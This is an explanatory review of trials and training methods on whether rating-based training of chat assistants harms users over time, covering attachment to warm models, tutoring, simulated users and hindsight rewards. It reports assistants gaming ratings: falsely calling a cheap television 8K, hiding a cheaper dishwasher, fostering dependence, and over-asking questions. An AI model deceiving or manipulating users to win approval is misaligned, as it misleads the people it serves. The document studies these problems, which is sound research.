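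Participants became more attached to the model over the month, even as it appealed to them less. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. That is less than half a point per conversation, far too little to notice when judging a single conversation. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect their reaction to the approaching end more than a steady build-up. Over the same month, they felt less understood by the model, and this decline was also steeper for the warm versions.

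At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. On average, the model's warmth made no clear difference to this choice. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, and nearly 16% of them felt worse afterwards.

The researchers also looked for participants whose attachment rose while their liking fell, which they treat as a sign of developing dependence, and found this pattern in about 23%. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, and it may include some people who were only reacting to the end of the study, given the jump in sadness in the last week.

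To check whether effects needed repeated contact, the team ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 other people talked to the model once and returned a month later. After a single conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on interest in future AI companionship. This is some of the best available evidence that an effect can build up across conversations that would each look harmless to a rater. The team randomly assigned people within each trial but not between the two trials, so direct comparisons between them are weaker.

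In one such comparison, people who discussed policy with the model for four weeks had somewhat better emotional health than people who had talked to it only once, although the paper's abstract claims that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit. People who spent the four weeks discussing their personal lives did not have better emotional health than the group that talked to it once. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have displaced something more useful, but their data don't show what.

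The researchers set the model's warmth, so the differences in engagement, attachment and mood can be attributed to it. A third of participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial, and heavy users of AI had 11 times the odds of having done so. Participants who felt sadder at parting also had a stronger wish for AI companionship later, but that association doesn't show which came first.

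Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically train on preferences from single interactions, when relationship-seeking behaviour is most attractive, and suggest that this may explain why current models are so sociable. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was not far below the moderate level that produced the most attachment in the trial.

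One would expect this trend if approval training favours warmth, but it would also appear if companies had deliberately written friendlier instructions for raters or decided that a friendly product sells better. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right because the researchers added the warmth after training and never varied the reward.

### Memory, voice and time spent

In the four-week trial, letting the model remember its user had little effect beyond making people see the model as slightly more of a friend and AI as more conscious. *Tailored to you*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, examined personalization more closely and found a similar result. In that study, 992 people talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a questionnaire,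 and a third had neither.

Over the five days, people became readier to act on the model's advice. They also felt closer to it and rated it as more competent and useful, and these three measures rose at about the same rate with and without personalization. Neither personalized version made people accept more of the model's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or regret more of what they had shared. But the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the model that remembered them, even though they didn't report disclosing more.

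After the study, people who had used the plain version or the one with memory were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Those whose model worked from a questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The researchers guess that the questionnaire version may have felt more like a machine and therefore less like a substitute for a person, but they did not establish this, and the result needs to be replicated.

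Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row or thinking about relationships all week. About one in ten people dropped out after the first session, and the analysis covers only those who finished. The growing closeness in this study contrasts with the declining sense of being understood over four weeks in the other study. This may mean that the early days of use don't predict later ones, though the two teams used different questions and models.

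In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. They found no overall effect of these assigned conditions on psychosocial outcomes.

The clearer pattern was that people who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, as Clark (2025) reports in a summary that shares the study's title. People who trusted it more also tended to become more emotionally dependent.

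The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so this doesn't establish that heavy use makes people lonely. Loneliness may have led to the heavy use, or something else may have caused both. Somebody whose closest friend moves away in the second week might chat more and feel worse for the rest of the month. Users also bring some of their trust with them, and the assistant earns or encourages the rest.

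*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that ChatGPT use was associated with less loneliness but also less contact with other people. Loneliness can fall across a whole group even if its heaviest users are lonelier. The article also notes that the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so seasonal changes in mood could account for some of the change in loneliness.

### An app built for well-being

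A six-week trial provides the strongest evidence here that a chatbot can help. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to an app called Flourish or a waiting list. Flourish asks users how they feel, talks with them through a chatbot named Sunnie and suggests a short activity, such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked students in the app group to use it at least twice a week.

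By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotion than the waiting-list group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. Their mindfulness and overall flourishing held steady but fell in the waiting-list group. The app had no significant effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues attribute this partly to not having recruited students with clinical problems.

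Psychologists wrote Sunnie's instructions to encourage contact with other people and action outside the app. That may be why loneliness fell in Sunnie's trial while the warm assistant in the four-week trial brought no lasting benefit, but the trials differ in too many ways to be sure. For example, Sunnie's participants were American students at the start of an academic year, while those in the four-week trial were a cross-section of British adults.

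The results deserve some caution. Most of the effects on well-being had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and with this many outcomes a few could be due to chance. Students on the waiting list knew they were missing out on the app, and those who had it may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. More than a quarter of students in each group had stopped answering the surveys by the sixth week.

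The trial also didn't measure dependence. Flourish rewards users with badges, counts their streaks and sends reminders, which are common ways to keep people coming back. It may use them for students' benefit, but we can't infer from an increase in well-being over six weeks how students would feel about losing the app after a year.

Flourish ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, general models whose training included human feedback, and its developers did not retrain them on students' data. As with GPT Tutor, instructions and surrounding software seem to have produced a benefit without a longer training horizon. This is evidence against the strong claim that approval training makes an assistant bad for people over time, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that approval training does not account for long-term effects, so product designers have to.

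### From a harmful effect to its cause

In each of these trials, the researchers randomly assigned something that sits between the training reward and the user.

| Study | Assigned at random | Left to the users |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Textbook, plain tutor or tutor with hints | Whether to ask for answers |
| Shen and Tamkin | Access to an assistant | Whether to delegate or ask questions |
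| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | Prior use of AI and openness to attachment |
| *Tailored to you* | Type of personalization | How much to disclose |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Time spent beyond the assigned use, and trust |
| Cachia and colleagues | Access to the app | How often to use it and which activities to do |

The reward horizon is responsible for a loss of skill only if training on immediate ratings made the model more likely to give answers, and this caused the loss. Bastani and colleagues provide good evidence that giving answers caused the loss, since the tutor that withheld answers did not lower exam scores, but they provide no evidence that training on immediate ratings made GPT-4 more likely to give them. The students asked for answers, so GPT-4 might have given them after any training that taught it to follow instructions.

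The evidence that approval training increases attachment has the same gap. Kirk and colleagues show that warmth increases attachment and that people prefer moderate warmth when they rate a single session, so approval training could plausibly make models warmer and users more attached. But a reward model may also penalize excessive warmth, and the developer may have added the warmth on purpose. The preference data are also inconclusive because participants rated a model they had been assigned, whereas raters in training usually choose between two responses to the same message.

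A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, using ratings collected at different times. Researchers would then randomly assign new users to the copies and compare the users' unaided skills, attachment and health some months later. The rating question would have to stay the same. If one copy learned from students' immediate satisfaction and another from their exam results a month later, the second might teach better just because it was trained on a measure of learning. That would be a good reason to use exam results, but it wouldn't show that the delay mattered.

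Separating the effect of what is measured from the effect of when it is measured would take four copies of the model. Two would be trained on users' satisfaction, measured immediately for one copy and after a month for the other. The other two would be trained on a skill test given at the same two times. If the immediate skill test worked as well as the delayed one, the problem with ordinary ratings would mainly be that they measure satisfaction rather than skill. If both delayed measures worked better than the immediate ones, timing would matter too.

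Such a test would be expensive because it would need about 6,300 people for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on emotional health of 0.05 standard deviations, the largest effect that the four-week trial did not rule out. Adjusting for how people felt beforehand would reduce that number. Effects on skill are probably easier to detect, since a single session with GPT Base lowered exam scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

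## Rewards for whole conversations

Rating whole conversations instead of single responses is a more direct way to lengthen the reward horizon. An early response can then earn credit for what happens several turns later. The standard example is a clarifying question, which gives the user nothing immediately but can lead to a better result.

### A three-turn example

In an invented example, a woman asks an assistant for a speech for her father's retirement party. The assistant can write a draft immediately, and she then spends two more turns correcting it. Or it can first ask how long she wants to speak and which stories she wants to tell, then write a draft from her answers and make one small change. Raters score each reply from 0 to 1 as it appears, and another rater scores the finished conversation on the same scale.

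| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Finished conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft straight away | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ask first | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The corrections score fairly well because each one does what she asked. The finished conversation scores only 0.5 because the speech is still a patched version of a draft based on a wrong guess.

The choice of opening reply depends on which of these numbers training uses. The last column below assumes that the assistant was equally likely to draft or ask at the start, that β is 0.1, and that the later replies don't change.

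| Reward for the opening reply | Drafting | Asking | Chance that the trained assistant asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2% |
| The sum of all three reply scores | 1.9 | 1.8 | 27% |
| The score of the finished conversation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 98% |

Ordinary approval training rewards the opening reply using only that reply's score. If the episode instead covers all three replies, an opening question also gets credit for the good draft it makes possible. This closes most of the gap between asking first and drafting immediately, but drafting still earns more reward. Asking earns more only when the rater judges the finished conversation, so the outcome depends on both the length of the episode and what the rater scores.

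A single final score makes it harder to tell which reply deserves the credit. Suppose a fifth of the conversations that begin with a question go wrong later and score 0.2. Asking still averages 0.76, well above drafting, but training on those conversations would make the model less likely to ask, even though the question was good. It takes many conversations for these errors to average out. Final scores are also scarcer, since a thousand eight-turn conversations can supply 8,000 ratings of replies but only 1,000 ratings of conversations.

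A rater who knows that questions often help could give the opening question a higher score. The immediate rating would then reflect the rater's forecast of the later turns. One experiment compared this approach with judging complete conversations.

### Comparing complete conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Before training the policy, they fit a preference model to predict which of two complete conversations a judge would prefer. The policy then holds two conversations from the same starting point, and the preference model compares them.

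A second model, called a value model, lets training credit each reply separately even though the only verdict comes at the end of the conversation. At each turn, it estimates how likely the conversation is to win its comparison. If conversations win more often than expected after a clarifying question, training makes that question more likely in similar situations.

Both conversations come from the current policy, so the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. In an idealized version of the method, Shani and colleagues prove that training converges on a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty for drifting from the starting policy is included. They don't need the Bradley-Terry assumption that every conversation has its own score. The assumption fails if a judge prefers conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no three scores could reproduce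 those choices.

At the end of training, each reply has a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(Q/α)

where α sets the strength of the drift penalty, as β did earlier. Q is the reply's chance of leading to a winning conversation, minus the penalties for drifting over the rest of it. This is the formula for single responses with Q in place of the immediate score, so a clarifying question can gain probability even if it would score poorly by itself.

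The researchers tested the method on conversations between a teacher and a student, both played by small language models. The teacher had to discover how the student liked to learn, for example through discussion rather than lectures. A much larger model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences for training.

The researchers built two kinds of single-turn baseline. In the first, the judge compared two possible replies by predicting how each would affect the rest of the conversation. In the second, the researchers continued the conversation from both replies and had the judge compare the endings. The table shows how often a separate language-model judge preferred each policy trained on complete conversations to the standard RLHF version of each baseline.

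| Trained on complete conversations | Preferred to the forecast baseline | Preferred to the continuation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 60% | 59% |
| MTPO | 61% | 60% |
| MTPO, with the starting policy mixed in | 65% | 63% |

Showing the judge how the conversation continued did not improve on forecasting. The policy trained on forecasts won 51.5% of comparisons with the one trained on continuations. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of this kind become outdated as the policy changes, because they describe how an earlier version would have continued the conversation. They also think forecasts poorly capture the effect of a single reply.

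The RLHF row best isolates the effect of changing the rated unit, since the training method stays much the same. Gemini Ultra, acting as judge, preferred RLHF on complete conversations to the forecast baseline 55% of the time with a 770-million-parameter teacher and 82% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one. With the smaller teacher, the mixed version of MTPO won 72% of its comparisons. So the benefit varied widely with model size, and part of MTPO's advantage came from the algorithm.

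Gemini Ultra judged these conversations, with no human raters. It also supplied the training preferences, so its judgments mainly measure how well each policy learned to produce conversations it prefers. Its instructions described a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity, enthusiasm and students who feel comfortable asking questions. The simulated student also took no exam, so a teacher could win without teaching anything.

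In a second task, the policy played a car dealer, and the reward was the sale price. Shani and colleagues note that opening with a high price may look like a mistake when judged alone but pay off by the end of the negotiation. Here the longer horizon serves the dealer at the customer's expense and gives the policy an obvious incentive to influence the customer.

### Simulating the turns that follow

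Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep the single reply as the thing to score but base the score on simulated later turns. They begin with a conversation so far and a possible reply. A language model playing the user, who has a goal that the assistant can't see, then continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is an average over several such continuations:

score = average of (task success − length cost + interactivity)

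Task success measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, for example whether code passes its tests. The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user must read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language-model judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

An example from CollabLLM shows why the extra turns matter. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately but also makes everything lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The CollabLLM model first asks what the user wants. The code scores higher on immediate helpfulness because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on immediate task success, since the code is wrong and the question isn't an answer. After two or three simulated turns, the question scores much higher than the code because the user has answered it and the assistant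 has written a working function.

The researchers use these scores to rank possible replies and train on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization. The pairs have the same form as ordinary preference data, but the preferred reply is chosen based on what happened next in the simulation. Because both replies follow the same conversation, the difference between their average scores estimates the effect of choosing one reply over the other. Comparing two complete conversations would not isolate this effect, since they may differ at every turn.

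This is close to the continuation baseline that performed no better than forecasts in the teaching experiment. CollabLLM may partly avoid that problem by running new simulations as the model changes. Versions that did so scored 13.0% on code and 16.5% on mathematics, compared with 12.3% and 15.5% for versions trained on a fixed set of pairs. These differences are consistent with old simulations becoming outdated, but they are too small to establish it.

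Wu and colleagues compared rewards based on simulated continuations of one, two and three turns with three kinds of immediate reward on a document-writing task. The simulated continuations led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity. Longer continuations generally helped, and the researchers considered two turns a good balance between benefit and computation. This was the paper's direct comparison with single-turn training, and it used simulated users throughout.

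The larger figures in the paper come from a different comparison, with a Llama model that had no further training, only instructions to ask questions. Across documents, code and mathematics, CollabLLM improved on this baseline by an average of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. Accuracy in mathematics, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The gain in interactivity is also less impressive because interactivity was part of the training reward.

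In a separate test, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 online workers to write a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% more satisfaction and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the untrained model. Among CollabLLM users, 57% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model.

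These results are useful because the workers judged their own documents after a full session. But the third assistant was the Llama model with instructions to ask questions, so no worker used an assistant trained on immediate rewards. The test therefore can't separate the improvement due to looking ahead from the improvement due to additional training of any kind.

Looking ahead can also teach a model to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But the trained model answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%. Some workers complained that it asked for information they had already given.

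### Many ratings of replies, few of conversations

CollabLLM makes up for scarce feedback by simulating it. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) instead divides the learning between two levels. The lower level uses plentiful ratings of single replies to learn a small family of competent policies, each with a different trade-off. The upper level then uses scarce ratings of whole conversations to choose among them.

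The method saves data because the upper level has little left to learn, and a learner generally needs fewer examples the closer it starts to the best policy. In the researchers' illustration, a policy has 50 adjustable numbers, and the lower level has already learned 49 of them from individual replies. Learning the last one takes 98% fewer long-term ratings than learning all 50. After counting the cost of the short-term ratings, the saving is about 88%. These figures assume that short-term and long-term success depend on nearly the same things. If the lower level has learned to write essays for students, and the family contains no policy that guides students instead, the upper level can't choose one.

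In the five-turn experiment, the lower level was a Llama 2 chat model with an adjustable balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The upper level received a description of the user, either a child who should avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate and relevant answers. It then picked one of two settings for the conversation, weighted 80 to 20 toward either harmlessness or helpfulness.

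Each conversation began with a question from a public dataset. A second Llama 2 model played the child or the expert, asked the follow-up questions and rated each reply. After five turns, a larger Llama 3 model judged whether the whole conversation was satisfactory for that user, and the upper level learned from these judgments.

The two-level method received the best conversation ratings overall. Each fixed setting worked best for only one kind of user. Some replies were acceptable individually but led to a harmful conversation over five turns, so choosing the setting with the highest reply ratings could lower the final conversation rating.

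The experiment shows that ratings of whole conversations can correct a choice based on ratings of individual replies. But only the two-level method could adapt to the user, so its advantage over the baselines comes from both a longer horizon and personalization. A written rule to be careful with children might have achieved much the same result. Language models played all the users and gave all the ratings.

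The method also doesn't plan from turn to turn. The upper level chooses one setting before the conversation begins, receives one final rating, and then moves on to a new user. That makes it a contextual bandit whose single action lasts five turns. Rastogi and colleagues leave policies that respond to a changing state for later work.

### How realistic is a simulated user?

An early reply can earn credit for later turns only if the user's later messages respond to it, and in many training conversations they don't. *TurnWise* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-4.1 writes the user's later messages by rephrasing the opening request or asking related questions. This can give a model practice with long conversations, but a clarifying question from the model would get no answer.

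Simulated users who do respond may still behave unlike people. To test how much this matters, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant in the same way but with different simulated users. One copy trained with a language model instructed to act like a person with a certain goal. Another trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models.

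Conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two language-model judges, who knew the user's goal, then scored each whole conversation. The table gives those scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and its last column comes from people.

| Assistant trained with | Score with the role-played user | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | People preferred it to the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
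| Role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the score by 20 points in conversations with that same simulator, but people could hardly tell the trained assistant from the original. Role-played users tend to be cooperative and write clear, predictable messages, while real people change direction, leave things out and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with role-played users can earn a high reward without becoming more useful.

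The difference also grew during a conversation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both trained assistants scored lower at later turns, but the score of the one trained with a role-played user fell faster. This is a particular problem for conversation-level training, because the later turns are supposed to supply the information that a single-turn reward lacks.

Replacing the model that role-played the user with a newer and larger one did not improve the assistant by a statistically significant amount. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator, however, raised the assistant's win rate over its starting version from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real requests. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), researchers had 11 open models write the user's next message. Here too, greater capability did not reliably help, as a model's accuracy on tasks did not predict how good its messages were.

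In the human test, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they chose between replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from their choice. Training used whole conversations, but people judged one reply at a time. If they passed over a clarifying question, they never saw where it would have led, so the 58% may understate the benefit of planning. The 58% also comes from a comparison with the starting assistant, so it doesn't show a gain over single-turn training.

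The result for role-played users seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used role-played simulated users but left human users more satisfied. The studies differ in their models, rewards and rating methods. CollabLLM's reward included a check on the finished document, code or answer, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on judges' opinions throughout. That check may have made it harder to score well just by suiting the simulator, but neither study tested this explanation.

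The real messages used for fine-tuning came from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As training changes the assistant, it may produce replies unlike any those people saw, and the simulator then has to predict their reactions without similar examples in its training data.

### Learning from what real users write next

Developers can avoid simulated users by training on conversations that have already taken place. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues treat the user's next message as feedback on the reply before it. They don't turn the message into a rating. The model reads its reply twice, once with the original conversation and once with the user's next message added, and training compares the probability of each word in the two cases:

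credit for a word = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the objection lowers the probability of the word "water" from 0.5 to 0.1. The word's credit is −1.6, and training makes it less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its credit is +0.05, so training leaves the correct part almost unchanged.

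This feedback can reflect the real consequences of a response. A user who runs code and pastes in the error message has learned something that a rater reading the code may have missed. The horizon extends to the next message, whether it arrives after ten seconds or two days.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to single prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and the 4-billion-parameter version's from 37.9 to 46.1. The smaller model's score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 9.0 to 7.8. These figures compare each model with itself before training, so they don't show whether a model learns more from follow-up messages than from ordinary ratings of the same replies.

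The method bases each reply's credit only on the message that follows it. If a misleading answer at turn three causes a problem that the user mentions at turn eight, the complaint counts as feedback on the reply at turn seven. The next message may also be a poor measure of the reply's quality. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes whatever the user is trying to obtain. If the user wants agreement and responds with delight to a false claim, training could reinforce the claim.

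They also tested the method on simulated users with different tastes and found that a model could adapt to one user through continued interaction. The model can carry what it learned into later sessions, but the method still doesn't reward long-run results, because each update depends only on the next message.

### After the chat closes

When whole conversations are rated, the episode ends with the chat instead of with each reply. The woman with the retirement speech may leave very pleased after 20 minutes, with a conversation that scores 0.9. That score won't change if one of the stories later embarrasses her father at the party.

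People can also miss harm when they rate whole conversations. Some Claude.ai users, for example, approved of conversations that had left them with false beliefs. A pleasant final exchange may hide a problem that was easier to see earlier, such as the assistant spending several turns talking the user out of a reasonable doubt.

A simulated user can't report what happened at the party because the simulation ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages doesn't fix this, because chat logs contain the thanks people typed before leaving but rarely record whether the advice worked. A more realistic simulator would produce more convincing thanks, even when the advice was just as bad. To cover the following month, developers would have to simulate what happens after the chat or collect outcomes from real people.

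Wu and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both give the simulated user a goal and reward the assistant for serving it. This works well for a retirement speech, but it creates another difficulty in the earlier essay example, where the student's stated goal was a finished essay. A conversation-level reward could make the assistant better at supplying one. It might learn to ask what grade she wants and how she usually writes. If those questions raised the score for writing the essay from 0.9 to 0.95 while the score for guiding her stayed at 0.7, training would multiply the odds of writing it for her by about 12 instead of 7.4.

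Some important results appear before the conversation ends. The Turkish students took their exam in the same session as their practice, so a developer could have extended the episode to include the exam. Training the tutor on the exam score would then have given it an incentive to withhold answers. But the developer would have to add that score to the reward, because the students did not notice that they had learned less. The episode would still exclude skills that fade over a term and attachment that grows over dozens of separate chats.

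## Feedback gathered after the consequences

A developer who wants training to reflect how the retirement party goes can simulate the party, ask the woman about it afterwards, or find an earlier signal that predicts the outcome.

### Simulating what happens next

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants using simulated outcomes. A language model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out, and the rater sees the result before rating the conversation.

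The method rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U be the total benefit that the customer gets from acting on the advice, with later benefits discounted. U depends on what the customer does and on the state of the world, such as whether a television has the promised resolution. Then:

foresight value = average U, with the state of the world drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

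hindsight value = average U, with the state of the world drawn from a world model's predictions

A world model predicts what follows from an action. An ordinary rating reflects the foresight value, so an assistant can raise the rating by making the customer too optimistic. The encouraging answer about the café biased its raters in the same way.

In one test case, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The product data listed two 8K sets, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 set with no resolution specified. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

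The assistant's words must affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer does. If the world model's prompt included the conversation, the model might simulate the $1,010 set as 8K and the customer as happy, and the false claim would earn as much reward as before. Developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't need to be very accurate, because its errors are the same whatever the assistant says. But the assistant can still steer people towards choices that the world model overrates. Suppose it overrates the prospects of new cafés by three points. The encouraging answer to the nurse would then score 7.0 and the cautious one 6.5, as they did with the biased raters. The developer can at least correct the world model by checking it against records of real cafés, whereas raters' optimism varies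 with what the assistant writes.

How far ahead the simulation runs also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that events after step N can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a weekly γ of 0.9 and weekly rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if the simulation stops immediately, about 1.1 if it runs for 20 weeks, and about 0.04 if it runs for a year. The limit covers only rewards that come after the simulation stops, so a year of wrong predictions would still mislead the rater.

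### The shopping study

For each kind of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons from a large language model that played the customer. The simulated customer visited two shops, made its choices and reported which shop's service it preferred. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on preferences given straight after the conversation, and another on those given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met its needs.

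The researchers then recruited 200 people to each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked the assistant about three products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

True utility in the table is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

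| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the one trained with hindsight. However, customers of the hindsight-trained assistant did much better, and their opinion of it hardly changed once they knew the outcome. Their immediate ratings also correlated with true utility, whereas the researchers found no significant correlation for the assistant with standard training.

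In a simulated test with the older Llama-2-7B, hindsight training raised true utility from −0.71 to 0.18. When the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, true utility still reached 0.12. This supports the claim that a rough simulation can help if the assistant can't influence it.

The study is weaker evidence about outcomes that take time. Participants finished in a median of just under five minutes, so the "hindsight" arrived within the session. They also shopped for things the researchers told them to want. Whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the assistant answers, so a rater with the product data could have caught the false claim immediately, as someone could have caught the repealed workplace policy. The models were small and date from 2023 and 2024. The results are good evidence that raters who lack the facts reward false claims, but they don't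 show that a language model can simulate how a career change or a quarrel will turn out.

Showing only part of the outcome allowed a different kind of deception. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The product data listed suitable machines at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said the $950 machine was the only one with adjustable racks. The customer later learned that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. To penalize this answer, the simulation would also have to show what the customer could have bought instead. Liang and colleagues tested a version that showed raters all the relevant information. This is possible for a choice among three dishwashers but much harder for a nurse's career options.

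### Asking people afterwards

Developers can instead wait for the real outcome and measure it through a survey, a test, or a record such as an exam grade or a returned purchase. The browser extension that prompted people for second ratings did this on a small scale. Using such data as a reward raises further problems.

One problem is credit assignment, or working out which actions deserve credit for a result. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, more than 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. That is about 25 messages per weekly user per week, or roughly 100 a month. If users answered a well-being survey once a month, each answer would have to serve as feedback on about 100 replies.

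A developer could give every reply the score for the whole month. A good recipe would then get a low score if the user's mother fell ill that month. Accidents like this average out over many users. But people ask about insomnia mostly when they are already having a bad time, so replies about insomnia would get low scores however good they were. This is called confounding, which means that something else affects both what the assistant does and how the user fares. Comparing different replies to similar questions helps, but the users who received them may still differ. Randomly assigning replies is more reliable because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the reply.

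Missing answers can distort the results even in a randomized trial. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users end up worse off. If 30% of them answer the survey, compared with 60% of the others, the developer hears from 60 people who are worse off and 480 who aren't. The measured rate of harm is 11% instead of the true 20%. A comparison between two versions of an assistant is wrong if one version makes its unhappy users less likely to answer. A charming assistant could instead persuade unhappy users to answer, and to answer kindly.

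Privacy limits how much data the developer can link. To credit individual replies, the developer has to connect someone's exam results or health to their conversations, which are often very personal. A trial that compares two versions of an assistant needs less data about each person, since the developer only has to know which version they used. But the trial can show only which version did better, not which replies made the difference.

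Results may also arrive too late. A developer that updates its assistant every few weeks will have replaced the version that gave the advice by the time a six-month survey comes back. The old results can still be used to train a reward model that scores the new assistant's replies, but the scores become less reliable as those replies differ more from the ones in the survey.

### How many users a comparison needs

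Random assignment removes confounding, but people's well-being still varies for many reasons unrelated to the assistant. Suppose a developer randomly assigns n users to each of two versions of an assistant and later compares the groups' average well-being. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ·√(2/n).

Under the usual 5% threshold, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

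n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ² users per group

| True difference, in standard deviations | Users per group | Invitations per group if a quarter reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of users needed to detect it. In the shopping study, the two assistants differed in true utility by about 0.8 standard deviations, so 25 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. A change in an assistant's tone may move general well-being by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and detecting that takes 40,000 people per group. The last column assumes that the people who reply resemble those who don't. If they differ, the estimate is biased, and a larger survey makes it more precise without reducing the bias.

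Measuring everyone's well-being beforehand reduces these numbers. If earlier well-being correlates at 0.7 with later well-being, adjusting for it cuts the number required by about half, from 40,000 to 20,400. Measuring a more specific outcome can help even more, because advice on a job interview probably affects whether someone gets the job more than it affects their satisfaction with life.

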